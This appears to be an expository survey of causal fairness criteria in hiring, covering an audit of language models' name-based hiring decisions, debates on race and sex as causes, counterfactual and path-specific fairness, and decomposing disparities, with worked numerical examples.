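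Gao and colleagues used the same method in June 2026 to test fourteen language models from eight providers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether the applicant should get a telephone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

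The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The table below shows a selection of the results, with the last column calculated from the counts of pairs.

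| Model | Release | Advantage of white names (points) | Pairs where only the white name got a "yes" | Pairs where only the Black name got a "yes" | Pairs where the name changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
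| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |

For gender, the audit tested thirteen models on 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

The last column of the table matters for the Carson test because that test concerns one particular person. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, but changing the name changed its answer more often than it changed GPT-3.5-turbo's. Researchers can see this by showing a model the same application twice with different names, using settings that should make it give the same answer to the same input. A human employer would remember the first reading. However, the audit did not compare two white names or two Black names, so some of these changes may be responses to small differences in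 wording that have nothing to do with race.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after initial training caused the reversal. The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one model from before the reversal. They also used one prompt throughout and turned off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family.

The audit tests the arrow from the name to the decision but not the arrow from race to qualifications, because the researchers gave both applicants in each pair the same qualifications. It also doesn't show whether a model gives too much weight to a particular college or to a gap in employment. A model that did not use names but rejected everyone from historically Black colleges would show no racial gap in the audit.

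This limit could matter in court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. A name-swapping test could show whether such software responds to names, but not whether it disadvantages these groups in other ways.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

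The statistician Paul Holland wrote in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a variable has effects only if someone could in principle change it, which seems to exclude race because nobody can assign a person a different one. Chen and Lin quote Pearl's reply: "Causation without manipulation? You bet!" Pearl holds that a structural equation can describe an effect whether or not anyone can manipulate its cause, as with the moon's effect on the tides.

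One response to Holland is to study a cause that researchers can change. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) study the effects of a decision-maker's perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. This also specifies when the cause occurs. If an employer first perceives an applicant's race when reading a résumé, everything already on the résumé came before that perception and so cannot be an effect of it.

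*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) shows why the date assigned to the perception of sex matters. Suppose biased interviewers give women lower scores and the firm hires strictly by score. An analyst who compares men and women with equal scores will find no discrimination, but she will find it if she dates the perception of sex to the start of the interview and counts the score as one of its effects.

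Intervening on perception gives the arrow A→Y a clear meaning, but it removes A→M from the graph, since the licence already exists when the employer reads the application. An analyst could study A→M separately by asking how training schools respond to women's names. Rahmattalabi and Xiang accept such wider inquiries but warn that causal inference becomes harder as the period grows. Some effects also involve no perception. For example, a different name on the form would not change how a construction worker performs in a strength test.

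VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, propose changing the mediator instead. They ask how much racial inequality would remain if different groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status. In the hiring example, if women received licences at random at the men's rate of 60%, the employer would hire 22% of women, and the gap with men would shrink from 20 points to 16. The remaining gap equals the natural direct effect in size, but interpreting it this way does not require imagining a woman as a man.

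It also does not explain why women have fewer licences, since the four points that disappear show only what equal licences would achieve. In *Rejoinder* (2014), VanderWeele and Robinson add that the meaning of the remaining gap depends on whether the analyst adjusts for socioeconomic status early or late in life. They also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour and other physical traits, the parents' physical traits, genetic background and cultural context. That reading requires all of these to be manipulable, at least hypothetically.

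Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, likewise treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can change. They recommend either exposing people to a racial cue, such as a name, or studying an element that varies within a racial group and can be changed. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won’t Cooperate with Reality*, largely endorses the approach but doubts that it manipulates race or even its elements. He thinks it manipulates the conditions under which people encounter and understand race.

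Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, combine this idea with separable components and apply it to school tests. One of their examples is a mathematics question about basketball from the 1980s SAT, an American college-entrance test. About 27% more boys than girls answered it correctly. They propose asking how a girl would have done with the exposure to sport typical of boys, instead of how she would have done as a boy. For a question about bicycles and tricycles, they similarly separate a pupil's English vocabulary from the other aspects of being an English learner.

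The comparison with nicotine is imperfect. In the smoking example, only smokers take in nicotine, and all of them do. Suk and Lyu's model likewise assumes that the component always coincides with group membership in existing data, but many girls play basketball and many boys do not. If exposure to sport varies among girls, it is an ordinary mediator, and researchers can use Sen and Wasow's second design to compare girls with more and less of it. Either way, a test-writer can act on the finding by replacing the question.

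### Whether mediators are part of race or sex

Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu argue that even if someone could change a person's race, a graph that shows race as a separate node with arrows to schooling, neighbourhood and income would misdescribe it. In their view, race is a social category, and such features are part of what it is to belong to it. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, report that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing diagrams of what a category causes with diagrams of what constitutes it.

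A simpler case shows why this would undermine edge interventions. Being a university student consists partly of being enrolled. A graph with an arrow from "student" to "enrolled" would treat two descriptions of one fact as cause and effect. Nobody could change whether a person is a student while keeping their enrolment the same, so an intervention that changed student status along other arrows but not this one would have no meaning. If schooling is related to race in this way, asking how an employer would treat a white applicant with a Black applicant's schooling is similarly confused.

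Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactuals about social categories often require an incoherent theory of what those categories are. This objection is much stronger for some mediators than for others. A licence to drive a forklift is not part of being a man. Having attended a women's college, or wearing a hairstyle associated with Black Americans, is closer to being part of the category. An experimenter who changes the name on a résumé but leaves the women's college in place has to decide whether the college is a qualification or another sign of the applicant's sex.

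Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, reply that a structural model can represent the connection between a category and other features. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. They assume that sex affects both, so in their model her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They criticise studies such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's for changing the attribute and leaving everything else the same.

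This reply answers the complaint that the comparison ignores the social consequences of sex, but it does so by changing sex everywhere, which is a node intervention. It therefore doesn't defend changing the bank's response to sex while leaving salary alone. It also keeps the arrows from sex to salary and balance, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger proposes manipulating a signal of race, meaning something that reliably tracks race, such as a name. He doubts that anyone could change only a person's race, but he also argues that neither perceptions of race nor elements of race can explain even simple experiments on discrimination. A researcher can print a different name on a résumé whether race is a single trait, a bundle or a social position. An employer who responds to the name is presumably responding to what it indicates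 about the applicant.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge the appeal to perception and stress that the dispute has legal consequences. Social scientists and some Supreme Court Justices define disparate treatment, one form of racial discrimination, as an outcome caused by race. If what an employer perceives as race already includes ideas about class, schooling or neighbourhood, a name swap changes them all together. The experiment would still show that the employer responds to the name, but not which of those ideas causes the response.

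Name-swapping experiments can also test decisions made before the employer's, wherever someone else responded to a signal of sex such as a name. For example, a training school may have rejected women's applications, or a lender may have refused to fund their courses. Together, such experiments could explain part of the arrow from sex to the licence. They would miss anything that no single decision-maker controls, such as a girl's expectation that she would not be welcome in a trade. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause when the conditions for inferring causation fail, as it argues they often do. An analyst might well withhold judgement on whether sex causes expectations like the girl's, while still treating the employer's response to a name as an established effect.

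## Fairness criteria that change the protected attribute everywhere

The simplest fairness criteria compare observed decision rates across groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. A looser guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Neither accounts for what caused the rates, and Nabi and Shpitser's example of prior convictions shows that this can be badly misleading.

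| | Men hired | Women hired | Rate in the raw data | Rate if everyone had this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 6% | 1% | 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595 | 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035 |
| No conviction | 20% | 5% | 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 |

The lower raw rate is 87% of the higher one, so this employer satisfies the guideline and even seems to slightly prefer people with convictions. But under intervention, the rate with a conviction is only 28% of the rate without one.

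Comparing people of the same sex would fix this case, but Nabi and Shpitser point out that analysts cannot always measure the confounder. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) identifies a problem that remains even when every variable is measured. It constructs two models with the same joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features, the outcome and its best possible prediction. In one model, the best prediction uses a single feature, which could be a legitimate qualification, while in the other it combines a different feature with the protected attribute. No statistic computed from the data can distinguish the two models, so a criterion that classifies the best prediction as fair in only one of them has to refer to the causal model.

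### No average total effect

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose two criteria based on averages. A decision is "fair on average causal effect" if

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0,

so that setting the protected attribute to either value for everyone would produce the same average decision. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated" if the same holds among the people who actually have the attribute.

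The two criteria can disagree. Suppose that the employer still hired 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one, but hired 20% of women with a conviction and 6% of women without one. It would hire 13% of people whether everyone had a conviction or nobody did, so it meets the first criterion. But 99% of the people with convictions are men, so having a record lowers the hiring rate of people with convictions by 13.7 points, and the employer fails the second criterion.

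Khademi and colleagues estimate the second effect by matching each woman to a man with similar characteristics. They describe the result as what would happen if a woman were a man and everything else stayed the same. If sex affects those characteristics, matching on them estimates a direct effect rather than the total effect they define. In the original licence example, the total effect among women is −0.20, but matching on the licence gives −0.14. To estimate the total effect, an analyst should match only on characteristics that sex does not affect.

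### Counterfactual fairness

An average effect can be zero even when the effects on individuals are large. In one of the earlier models of training courses, everyone would have taken the other course if they had been of the other sex. If a firm hires exactly the people who took course 1, it hires half of the men and half of the women, so sex has no average effect on hiring. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had been of the other sex.

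For this reason, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the test to each individual. If X stands for a person's observed features and Y for the decision or prediction, they require

P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every y, every other value a′ of the protected attribute, and every combination of features. Checking this takes three steps. Consider the firm that hires everyone with a licence and nobody else, and a woman whom it rejects because she has none.

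1. *Abduction.* Work out what her features reveal about her background factors. In the structural equations for the licence, a woman has one if her first random number is below 0.4, so hers lies between 0.4 and 1.
2. *Action.* Set her sex to male.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute everything that follows. A man has a licence if his number is below 0.6, and one third of the range from 0.4 to 1 is below 0.6.

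Her chance of getting the job rises from zero to one third, so the firm is not counterfactually fair. The first step used her missing licence only as evidence about her, and the third step allowed it to change. This node intervention differs from the Carson test, which would hold the licence fixed. The result also depends on the equations. If separate random numbers determined whether she would have a licence as a woman and as a man, her chance would rise to 0.6 instead, although the data would look the same.

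A decision is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Few such variables may be available, so Kusner and colleagues also allow predictions based on hidden background factors, which the analyst must reconstruct from a causal model. Their best-known example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Suppose the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and U is aggressiveness, and accidents depend only on U. If A and U have equal variance, an insurer that predicts accidents from X alone will use 0.5X, and so charge members of the group half a unit more than equally aggressive drivers outside it. An insurer that uses both X and A will predict from X −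 A, which equals U, and charge equally aggressive drivers the same, so in this example the insurer has to know drivers' race to be counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues also predicted first-year grades using data on 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect college grades, admission test scores and law school grades, which left no unaffected feature to use. One of their models inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge" and had a root-mean-square error of 0.929. Another used the part of each score that race and sex do not predict and had an error of 0.918. Both were less accurate than a model that used everything (0.873) and one that left out only race and sex (0.894). These results are not evidence that the causal model is right, because the test of fairness assumed that it was.

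An algorithm's score can also fail to be counterfactually fair when the features do not fully reveal the hidden factor, because the algorithm then reports an average over the values consistent with the person's record. If it had to estimate the first random number in the licence example, it would report 0.2 for a woman with a licence, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.4. If she were a man, she would still have a licence, but the range would extend to 0.6 and the algorithm would report 0.3. Her score therefore changes with her sex, although a prediction based on the number itself would be counterfactually fair.

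### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the hidden factors are independent of the protected attribute. If the factors have the same distribution in both groups and the decision depends only on them, the decision also has the same distribution in both groups. They also prove that anyone can turn a predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by "trivially" modifying it, which means declaring its output to be the hidden factor.

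*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects the second result. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, objects that calling a quantity a hidden factor does not make it one. The firm that hires everyone from course 1 satisfies demographic parity, so Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat its decision as a background factor that sex does not affect. This is true in the model where sex has no influence on the choice of course but false in the model where everyone would have switched, and both models produce the same data.

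Silva also gives an abstract counterexample. The predictor is the number of standard deviations by which a normally distributed feature lies above or below the average for the person's group, so it has the same distribution in both groups and satisfies demographic parity. Suppose the feature is a test score and an employer ranks applicants by this predictor, which means comparing men with men and women with women. If people's scores as men and as women are perfectly correlated, a man who scores one standard deviation above the average for men would, as a woman, score one standard deviation above the average for women, and the ranking is counterfactually fair. If the correlation is 0.5, he would on average score only half a standard deviation above the average for women, and the ranking is not counterfactually fair. Nobody takes the test as both a man and a woman, so no data can reveal the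 correlation.

Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they can choose the causal model in their setting, and they cite an earlier theorem that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model. Under that condition, their second result is correct but of little use to an applicant, who wants to know what would have happened in the world as it is. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless cites the equivalence as established and uses it as a reason to set counterfactual fairness aside.

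The first result has limits too. Suppose an employer ignores convictions and hires 20% of men and 5% of women. Changing an applicant's record would not change the decision, so the employer is counterfactually fair with respect to convictions. But it hires 19.85% of people with convictions and 5.15% of people without, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and nearly everyone without one is a woman. One could reply that sex should be protected as well. Kusner and colleagues wrote that we should typically expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected. Fawkes and colleagues read this as a requirement of the definition, but Silva says it never was.

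Selection can break the link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity even when nothing confounds the attribute in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues assume that birth sex is as good as random in that population, and prove that all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity among applicants if and only if sex is also as good as random among those who apply. If it is not, an analyst who fits the usual kind of model to the applicants will get demographic parity but no guarantee of counterfactual fairness.

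*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the group fairness criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on why the attribute and the outcome are associated in the data. The result assumes that the attribute and the outcome do not affect each other and that no causal effects happen to cancel out.

| Source of the association | Example | Equivalent group criterion |
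|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes by one group more often | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the outcome | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalized odds: equal prediction rates among people with the same true outcome |
| Selection that depends on the features | A bank has data only on people who chose to use it | Calibration: equal outcome rates among people with the same prediction |

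*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) finds that, in its model, counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity among people with the same value of a latent variable. All these equivalences rest on causal assumptions, and *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) emphasises that two people who disagree about the causes can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same predictor. Equal rates across groups never establish counterfactual fairness, but unequal rates refute it in the simplest case, where nothing confounds or selects on the attribute and the decision depends only on the hidden factors.

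### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid interventions on race or sex, which they consider hard to conceptualise, and intervene on a proxy instead. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a name. A decision Y shows no proxy discrimination based on P if

P(Y | do(P = p)) = P(Y | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. This is also a node intervention, but on a different node.

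Suppose employers in the licence example learn an applicant's sex only from the name, and half of the applicants are women. The original employer would hire 35% of applicants if all applications had men's names and 20% if they all had women's names, so it discriminates by proxy. The firm that hires everyone with a licence would hire 50% either way, so it does not discriminate by proxy, even though the total effect of sex on its decisions is −0.20.

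Deleting the proxy from the data may not be enough. Imagine that telephone interviewers take two points off an applicant's score when they see a woman's name, and that women also score three points lower because they have had less access to training. If P is 1 for a woman's name and N is noise, the score is

X = −3A − 2P + N.

A firm that deletes the names and ranks applicants by X still discriminates by proxy, because the interviewers' penalty remains in the score. To remove the penalty, the firm has to keep the names and rank by X + 2P. The three points lost through training remain, since the criterion concerns only the name. The firm also has to know the causal effect of the name. If names match sex almost perfectly, applicants with women's names will score nearly five points lower on average, and a firm that added five points would favour women's names by three.

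The same work defines a second criterion, unresolved discrimination, which requires no intervention. The analyst labels some variables as resolving, meaning that the protected attribute affects them in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the licence (M) is resolving, then A→M→Y is acceptable and A→Y is not. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint, under which every path is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. Looking only for proxies is the benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy.

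| Criterion | Firm that hires everyone with a licence | Firm that ignores the licence and prefers men |
|---|---|---|
| No average total effect | Fails | Fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails |
| No proxy discrimination by name | Passes | Fails |
| No unresolved discrimination, with the licence as resolving | Passes | Fails |

Labelling variables is easier than judging every path, which Kilbertus and colleagues describe as tedious, but the choice of labels can decide whether a disputed path is acceptable without anyone noticing. At the construction agency, it was unclear whether to accept the path A→M→W→Y, from sex through the number of children and the strength test to the decision. Two labels seem reasonable here, but labelling the test as resolving makes the path acceptable, because it passes through the test, while labelling the number of children as a proxy makes the path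 suspect.

### When total effects condemn too much or too little

A criterion based on the total effect of sex counts every path from sex to the decision, including those that many people accept. Across Berkeley's 101 departments in 1973, 44.2% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants were admitted, largely because women applied to departments that were harder to get into. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the usual model of this case. Under counterfactual fairness, Berkeley's admissions were therefore unfair even if every department treated men and women identically. Kusner and colleagues themselves consider the path through choice of course acceptable if that choice is under the applicant's control, and their appendix sketches a variant that exempts selected paths.

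Silva defends the stricter criterion in cases where the causal path is unjust. For example, a business owner may be more likely to default on a loan because local customers are prejudiced. A bank that predicts default as accurately as possible will pass that prejudice on. A counterfactually fair prediction will not, but the risk of default remains, and Silva suggests that public funds or tax incentives could help to share it. This argument works for loans but is much less convincing for a firm that needs licensed forklift drivers, because the firm cannot let an unlicensed woman drive a forklift on the grounds that she would have had a licence if she had been a man.

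Even when correction is the aim, its size depends on the model. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but in the usual model an average applicant with the disability is equivalent to an average applicant without it. Silva replies that if the disability can only lower grades, a counterfactually fair predictor will rank this applicant at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. This fixes the direction of the correction but allows it to be zero. If the two groups of applicants had similar grades, a model fitted only to applicants would give a correction of roughly zero.

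The opposite failure occurs when routes cancel out. Suppose that 50% of men and 75% of women hold the licence, and that another employer hires as follows:

| | Hiring probability with a licence | Hiring probability without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The employer hires 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of men and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 40% of women. With no confounding, the average total effect is zero and demographic parity holds. But if the employer treated men as women while they kept their own licences, it would hire 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30% of them. The direct effect of being a woman is −0.10, and women's higher rate of holding licences adds 0.10 back. A woman would have a better chance of being hired if the employer treated her as a man, whether or not she has a licence.

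Counterfactual fairness detects a problem here. If a single random number determines each person's licence, as before, a woman without a licence would also have lacked one as a man, but her chance of being hired would have been 0.2 instead of 0.1. However, counterfactual fairness doesn't always detect a problem when routes cancel. The insurer's premium, X − A, satisfies it because the premium rises by one unit through the group's preference for red cars and falls by one unit through a direct response to race. Two people with equally red cars therefore pay different amounts because of their race, which the Carson test would forbid in employment. Although the total effect is zero either way, the insurer's discount is a correction if the route through the car is considered unfair, and discrimination if the direct route is considered unfair.

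## Fairness criteria that change the protected attribute along chosen routes

A path-specific fairness criterion lists forbidden routes from the protected attribute to the decision. An analyst changes the attribute on those routes, leaves it as it was on the permitted ones, and checks whether the decision changes. Y_F(a, a′) denotes the decision when the forbidden routes carry a and the permitted routes carry a′. When a = a′, it equals the ordinary response Y(a). In the hiring graph, if A→Y is forbidden and the licence route is permitted, Y_F(a, a′) is Y(a, M(a′)).

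Published criteria of this kind differ in whose decisions they average and in which value of the protected attribute they use as the baseline. These choices can change whether an employer counts as fair, even when everyone agrees on which routes to use.

### No direct effect

The simplest criterion forbids only A→Y. It requires

E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)] = 0,

so the natural direct effect must be zero. This is an edge intervention, averaged over all applicants, with one group as the baseline. With men as the baseline, the firm that hires everyone with a licence passes, and the original employer fails with an effect of −0.16.

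An employer can pass a fairness test based on the average direct effect of sex and still treat men and women differently. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the applicants are older, so these differences cancel out and the average direct effect is zero. But the women who apply tend to be younger than the men, so treating them as men would raise their hiring rate by about 3.5 points. Within either age group, the difference is the full 20 points.

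Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if the other is zero whenever it is zero. Among the measures of the direct route that they compare, the natural direct effect is the least powerful. Averaging the effect within each sex is more powerful, averaging it within each combination of background characteristics is more powerful still, and comparing people who also share the same mediators is the most powerful.

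The earlier example of an employer that hires 50% of women without a licence shows what the last step adds. The employer's natural direct effect is zero, but comparing people with the same licence status reveals that it favours one sex among those with a licence and the other among those without. This example is also a useful test for the other criteria.

### A bound on the effect of the forbidden routes

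In 2017, Zhang, Wu and Wu tied discrimination to path-specific effects. They separated direct discrimination, along A→Y, from indirect discrimination, along routes through mediators that the decision-maker cannot justify using. Nabi and Shpitser generalised the idea to any set of forbidden routes, provided that the data determine the effect. Their criterion is

ε_l ≤ E[Y_F(a, a′)] − E[Y(a′)] ≤ ε_u,

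where ε_l and ε_u are the limits of the discrimination that society is willing to tolerate. The average covers the whole population, and the baseline a′ is a group that the analyst chooses. The limits can also apply to a ratio. In a study of reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser let the odds differ by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05. The original employer would fail badly on that scale, since its treatment of women multiplies the odds of being hired by 0.46.

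At the construction agency, suppose that the tribunal permits only A→W→Y, the route from sex through strength to the decision. A→Y and A→M begin only forbidden routes, so they carry a, and both the agency and the strength test respond to M(a). A→W begins only the permitted route, so it carries a′. The response is therefore

Y(a, M(a), W(a′, M(a))).

For the woman with two children, a′ is her actual sex and a is male, which gives the rating of 68 found earlier. Nabi and Shpitser's printed formula isolates the permitted route instead. An agency that reduced its value to zero would have to stop responding to sex differences in strength, but could still penalise women for having children.

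This is an edge intervention, and the formula given earlier for this graph determines its average. If the tribunal objects only to A→Y, however, the effect can't be calculated, because the number of children and the hiring decision share a hidden cause. Nabi and Shpitser report that Zhang, Wu and Wu dealt with such cases by removing routes from the causal model until they could compute the effect. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", since the altered model no longer describes the process that people object to. They would rather measure the hidden cause, calculate a range for the effect, or place the limits on a larger effect that includes the route.

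The last of these works only if the added routes change the score in the same direction. For the woman with two children, A→Y lowers the score by 6 points and the three forbidden routes together lower it by 20, so a limit on the total also limits the part. But if the agency added 5 points for each child instead of subtracting 3, the three routes would contribute −6, +10 and −8. Their sum, −4, is smaller in size than the direct effect the limit is meant to control.

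### The same test for one applicant

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the test to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the forbidden routes. For someone with features x in group a′, this requires

E[Y_F(a, a′) | X = x, A = a′] = E[Y | X = x, A = a′].

The baseline is the person's own group. If every route is forbidden, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness.

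The calculation follows the same three steps as counterfactual fairness, except that the second step changes the attribute only on the forbidden routes. Chiappa and Gillam work through a linear model with the same four routes as the construction agency example and the same single permitted route. For the woman with two children, the calculation again gives a rating of 68.

The employer with opposite preferences fails this test, which compares each man's chance with the chance he would have if treated as a woman. That treatment would lower a licensed man's chance from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise an unlicensed man's from 0.2 to 0.5. The same employer passes Nabi and Shpitser's test because their average over everyone is zero when men are the baseline.

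The individual test often needs information that no data contain. When the licence route is permitted, Y(1, M(0)) requires only a man's actual licence status. When the route is forbidden, the analyst needs to know whether he would have had a licence as a woman. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that this requires the joint distribution of both responses, M(0) and M(1), which nobody observes. Earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming that each variable equals some function of its parents plus noise, so that the noise inferred from one response can be used to calculate the other.

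Chikahara and colleagues avoid that assumption by targeting the probability that a person's two decisions differ:

P(Y_F(a, a′) ≠ Y(a′)).

If this is zero, no individual is affected. For the employer with opposite preferences, it is 0.24 if one random number settles each person's hiring, even though the average effect is zero. This probability also depends on a joint distribution that nobody observes, but Chikahara and colleagues prove that it is at most

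2[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)],

where p and q are the hiring rates under the two settings. An analyst can estimate both rates.

A serious weakness of the bound is that it is close to zero only if nearly everyone would be hired under both settings, or nearly no one would. The firm that hires everyone with a licence never responds to sex directly, so the true probability is zero, but the bound is 0.96 because the firm's hiring rate is 0.6 under both settings. We therefore can't tell from a high value whether a firm is fair to individuals in this sense, although a low value shows that it is.

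### Each person's actual group as the baseline

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, let the permitted routes transmit each person's actual group. For every value a of the protected attribute, they require

E[Y_F(a, A) | S] = E[Y | S],

where S is any summary of people's features that the analyst chooses. With no features in S, the criterion compares averages over the whole population. If S contains every feature and every route is forbidden, it becomes counterfactual fairness.

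Suppose that half of the applicants in the hiring example are women and only A→Y is forbidden. The original employer hires 28% of applicants. With applicants' licences unchanged, it would hire 20% if it treated everyone as a woman and 35% if it treated everyone as a man, so it fails the criterion in both cases.

The employer with opposite preferences hires 40%. Treating everyone as a woman would leave that figure unchanged, because the effects on men cancel. Treating everyone as a man would lower it to 35%, because fewer women have licences and the effects on them do not cancel. This employer therefore fails, although it passed when men were the only baseline. A different mix of licences among women could make the effects on them cancel too, so putting the licence into S is safer.

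Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with college admissions. In their graph, race (A) affects an applicant's educational opportunities (E), which affect both college preparation and the admission test score (T). Preparation also affects the score. The committee sees only race and the score when it makes its decision (Y). A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but object to the path A→E→T→Y, where better opportunities raise the score through test coaching without improving preparation.

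Both routes begin with A→E, so opportunities (E) are a recanting witness. The college therefore could not compute the response from its records, even if they covered every variable in the graph.

The same framework can express a very different list of forbidden routes. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a college that permits the direct use of race for affirmative action but forbids the influence of race through culturally biased tests.

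### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity

All these criteria concern the effects of the protected attribute, but a gap between two groups can also come from something the attribute does not affect. In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim showed how to split an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts, where the spurious part comes from common causes.

Let A be a prior conviction, with the licence and hiring rates of the original example. Let the employer also add 10 percentage points to the chance of anyone who lives near the site. Of the people without a conviction, 70% live nearby, compared with 30% of those with one, and where people live doesn't affect who has a licence. The employer then hires 45% of people without a conviction and 21% of people with one. We can get from one figure to the other in three steps:

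| Group and setting | Hiring rate | Change | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a conviction, as they are: E[Y(0) \| A = 0] | 0.45 | | |
| The same people, if the employer treated them as having one: E[Y(1, M(0)) \| A = 0] | 0.29 | −0.16 | Direct |
| The same people, if their licences changed too: E[Y(1) \| A = 0] | 0.25 | −0.04 | Indirect |
| People with a conviction, as they are: E[Y(1) \| A = 1] | 0.21 | −0.04 | Spurious |

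The first two steps change the value of A for a fixed group of people, and the last compares two groups under the same value of A.

The conventions differ between papers. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, define the indirect and spurious parts in the reverse direction, so their formula subtracts them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) measures the indirect effect while the employer still treats everyone as having no conviction. Here that effect is −0.06, and the three parts no longer add up to the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim's longer 2022 work averages the two possible orders, which would give a direct part of −0.15 and an indirect part of −0.05.

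The split also explains why the raw hiring rates in Nabi and Shpitser's conviction example were almost equal. If the people without convictions had one, their hiring rate would fall by 4.1 points. The hiring rate of people with convictions is 4.9 points higher than that reduced rate because nearly all of them are men. Together, these differences give people with convictions a misleading raw advantage of 0.8 points.

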